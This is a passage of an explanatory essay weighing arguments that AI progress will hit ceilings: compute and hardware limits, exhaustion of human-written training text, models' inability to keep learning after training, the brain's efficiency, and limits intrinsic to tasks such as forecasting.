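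Fu and Dettmers disagree less about what AI is good for. In their debate on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Fu said that AI agents could already handle the difficult work of writing chip programs, and Dettmers told listeners to "use agents or be left behind".

### Gains that did not come from more computing

Dettmers's conclusion depends on scaling being the main source of progress, and Kaplan's account of Anthropic's algorithmic gains suggests that recently it wasn't. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the state of the art, used fewer than 10^26 training operations, less than five times as many as GPT-4. If training compute had grown fourfold a year, it would have reached 64 times GPT-4's level after three years.

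backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays a clarification that the figure includes reasoning training as well as pretraining. The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. In the same thread, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more.

A shortage of chips did not keep these runs small. A hundred thousand H100s working at 20 per cent of capacity could do 10^26 operations in about two months, and xAI alone had more than five times that many chips. The price of chips also does not determine the price of AI performance. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology.

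Dettmers could reply that better algorithms need chips too, because researchers have to test their ideas. Kaplan still regards computing as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. If labour and research computing both grow tenfold, progress becomes ten times as fast, but if only labour does, it becomes about 3.5 times as fast. In this model, a halt in the supply of chips would slow research considerably without stopping it.

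The hardware argument has explained scaling better than it has predicted capability. METR estimates that in the year after Dettmers wrote, Anthropic improved its models about twice as fast as before. Most of those models needed less computing than outsiders had assumed.

### The distance to physical limits

Physics sets a ceiling on hardware efficiency, and researchers have estimated how far away it is. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, starts from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At that limit, one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits. If each arithmetic operation erases about ten bits, a perfect conventional chip could do 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Forethought estimates that today's chips do about 10^13, which leaves room for a three-millionfold improvement.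 For chips of the present type, it cites an estimate of only about a 200-fold improvement.

If developers put the whole two-hundredfold gain into training, the 2020 scaling law implies a loss only about 23 per cent lower. The loss of OpenAI's models fell by the same proportion between GPT-3.5 and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. The comparison is rough because the law was fitted to different text, but it suggests that present chip designs have room for about one more improvement of that size without better algorithms or more chips.

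Forethought expects far more from software, about twelve further tenfold gains in efficiency, but this estimate is much shakier. Forethought compares an imagined GPT-6, trained with 10^29 operations, with a human lifetime of learning, which it puts at 10^24. Kaplan's figure for those Claude models, 10^26, is only 100 times the human one. If they are as capable as the imagined GPT-6, the same method leaves about nine tenfold gains instead of twelve.

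### How much human text is left

The second argument starts from the amount of text that people have written. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, updated 2024) estimates the size of the web from Google's index, which held about 250 billion pages with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At about four bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allowed for the uncertainty in each number gave 510 trillion, with a 95 per cent range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

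Much of the web is junk, and the researchers judged that, after removing duplicates, developers could use between 10 and 40 per cent of it without a serious loss of quality. But developers can also train on good text several times. After both adjustments, Epoch AI's summary of the update, *Will we run out of data?*, puts the supply at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

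The largest training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in 2028. The researchers put that date between 2026 and 2032 and concluded that public human text could not sustain scaling beyond this decade.

Whether the supply of text is nearly used up depends on how developers split their computing between larger models and more text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and the recipe from Hoffmann and colleagues uses about 20 tokens per parameter. But smaller models are cheaper to run, so developers often train them on much more text than that. Nesov guesses about 60 tokens per parameter for some of Anthropic's models, and Kim and colleagues report ratios as high as 2,000 in practice. The table shows how much text a run of 10^26 operations needs at each ratio.

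| Tokens per parameter | Text needed | Share of a 300-trillion-token supply |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 trillion tokens | 6% |
| 60 | 32 trillion tokens | 11% |
| 2,000 | 183 trillion tokens | 61% |

Developers could increase their computing several hundredfold before running out of data at the first ratio, but less than threefold at the last. They could still scale further by building larger models, though these would cost more to run.

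### Repeated text and synthetic text

Kim and colleagues studied what a developer should do when computing is plentiful but text is scarce. They note that the amount of web text grows by only about 3 per cent a year. To simulate a severe shortage, they trained their models on just 200 million tokens of web text.

With the standard recipe, the loss eventually rose if the team repeated the text too often or made the models too large, because the models memorised the text instead of learning from it. The team then strengthened weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's internal numbers small, to about 30 times its usual level. The loss now fell steadily as the models grew, towards a floor that the team estimated at 3.43 by fitting a curve. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models lowered the estimated floor to 3.34, and retuning those models lowered it to 3.27. The team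 estimated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match their best combination of methods.

The text was the same throughout, so the standard recipe's best result was not the limit of the data. A fivefold saving in data equals nearly two years of growth in training sets at the historical rate. However, the experiments used models with at most 1.4 billion parameters, and the floors are extrapolations. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), which also covers only small models, reports that the best recipe can need so many sequential training steps that a developer runs out of time even with unlimited chips.

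Developers can also have models write new text. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens from a collection of 20 trillion. A partner company generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the collection. About 6.5 trillion of those were reworded web pages, which may be easier to learn from than the originals but contain few new facts. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a recipe that uses only synthetic data.

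Nobody outside the leading companies knows how far synthetic text can stretch the supply of training data. Based on small experiments, Patel and Han attribute most of the recent efficiency gains in pretraining to better data. They warn that these gains would stall if synthetic text could not stretch the supply, though they have no active reason to expect this.

Reasoning training also relaxes the limit, because the model learns from its own attempts at problems. This requires problems with checkable answers, but little new human text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's data. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

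A shortage of text would therefore put a ceiling on one method, pretraining on what people have published, and that ceiling rises as training recipes improve. Villalobos and colleagues forecast a range of dates for the shortage starting in 2026, the year OpenAI's loss started to fall faster. That doesn't refute the forecast, whose central date is still two years away, but the published losses show no sign of the shortage yet.

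### Models that stop learning when training ends

The third argument is the hardest to answer with more chips or more text. Once a developer releases a model, its parameters usually stay fixed. The model can use the text it is given, called its context, but it retains nothing once that text is gone. A new employee, by contrast, can learn from a mistake and do the job differently the next day, and after a year knows things about the job that nobody has written down.

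People also learn from far less data than language models do. Someone who heard or read 20,000 words a day for 20 years would take in about 146 million words. Trinity Large trained on the equivalent of nearly 14 trillion, more than 90,000 times as many.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, doubts that language models will acquire this ability. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate what people write. But a year's work on a new theory changes a mathematician's brain, and therefore what the mathematician writes. To imitate the whole year, a model with fixed parameters would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes using only the text in its context. Byrnes doubts that imitation can teach a network to do this.

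Yann LeCun thinks language models are limited by their training data and training objective. In talks, he has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received roughly 2 million bytes a second through the optic nerves. That comes to about 10^14 bytes, as much as the text used to train a large language model, and nearly all of it concerns the physical world. He wants machines that learn from such data to predict the results of actions. However, people who are blind from birth learn to reason well without any of this visual data, which weakens the comparison.

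Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well on cases close to their training examples and badly on cases further away. If he is right, they do worst in unfamiliar situations, where a worker most needs to learn.

All three describe a ceiling on a method, and each has in mind a different kind of machine that would exceed it. LeCun's would learn from the senses, Marcus's would be a hybrid with explicit symbols, and Byrnes's would learn more like a brain does. Byrnes expects such a machine to be extremely capable, which is why he works on its safety.

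One reply is that an agent can use notes in place of memory, writing what it has learned in a file and reading the file the next day. This works for facts and instructions, but it is less clear that it works for skills. The poor results with practice on EBR-bench, the board-game test, suggest that models don't yet make up for the missing ability.

Developers also retrain their models. Nesov infers from the published loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic probably continue pretraining existing models between releases. Each new version could in principle learn from millions of customers, which no human worker can do. But customers may not want to share what they know, and training on new material can damage what a network learned earlier.

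Reasoning training also weakens Byrnes's argument, because it rewards a model for succeeding rather than for imitating. The successful attempts can include ones that no person has written down. The model's parameters change during this training, but they still stop changing when it ends.

Finally, the missing ability may matter less than it seems. OpenAI's models produced their September result on the equations of fluid flow without learning as people do. If lacking this ability sets a ceiling, that ceiling is above some of the hardest problems in mathematics, but it could be much lower for a job that depends on years of unwritten knowledge about one company and its customers. The events of 2026 weakened this argument the least of the three, because that year's gains came mostly in other abilities.

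### The brain as an existence proof

None of these arguments covers every possible machine. A ceiling on all machines could not be lower than human ability, because the brain is itself a physical system. The brain runs on about 20 watts, while an H100 GPU draws up to 700.

A human brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours over 20 years. At the efficiency Forethought attributes to today's chips, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 2.8 million kilowatt-hours, nearly 800 times as much, even if the chips are never idle. It is therefore possible to reach human ability with far less energy than developers now use.

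*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* makes a reasonable case that the amount of computing a brain does is an upper bound on what a machine needs to match it, since a better algorithm might need less. Engineers can't work out how to copy the brain just from knowing that it exists, though. Evolution also shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, and some of that process might fairly count toward the computing needed for training.

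Dettmers also argued in an earlier essay that brains compute far more than people assume. A reader in *comments on the singularity is nowhere near* objected that his analysis would be much more reasonable for whole brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a brain. A machine that matches human ability need not simulate every cell, just as an aeroplane need not simulate a bird's feathers.

*Brain Efficiency* explores the possibility that the brain is already highly efficient, in which case general AI would need similar amounts of computing and data. Forethought thinks there is a lot of room above the brain, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution searches blindly. Even if nothing can be more efficient than a brain, an AI system can be much larger than one. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. A limit on efficiency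 would therefore mean that great ability takes a lot of resources, but it would not cap ability at the human level.

### Limits that apply to any mind

Some tasks have ceilings that no machine can pass. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. This limit applies to people and to any computer, whatever its hardware.

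Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, suggested in 2025 that some practical tasks have limits too, and that people may already be close to them. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They reason that much of the remaining error is irreducible, as with the loss on unpredictable text.

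Weather forecasting shows how such a limit can arise. Suppose small measurement errors double every two days. A forecaster who measures everything twice as accurately can forecast two days further ahead. Forecasting 20 days further ahead takes ten doublings, or measurements about 1,000 times as accurate. A more intelligent forecaster with the same instruments could forecast only slightly further ahead.

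This is the only argument in the debate for a ceiling near the human level that would apply to any machine, but it covers only particular tasks. A machine that could forecast elections no better than a good team of people might still far surpass them at chemistry or engineering. It is also hard to know in advance which tasks have such a limit. Election forecasters don't know how far they are from theirs, and chess players improved for centuries without knowing how far they were from perfect play. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the distance in chess turned out to be large.
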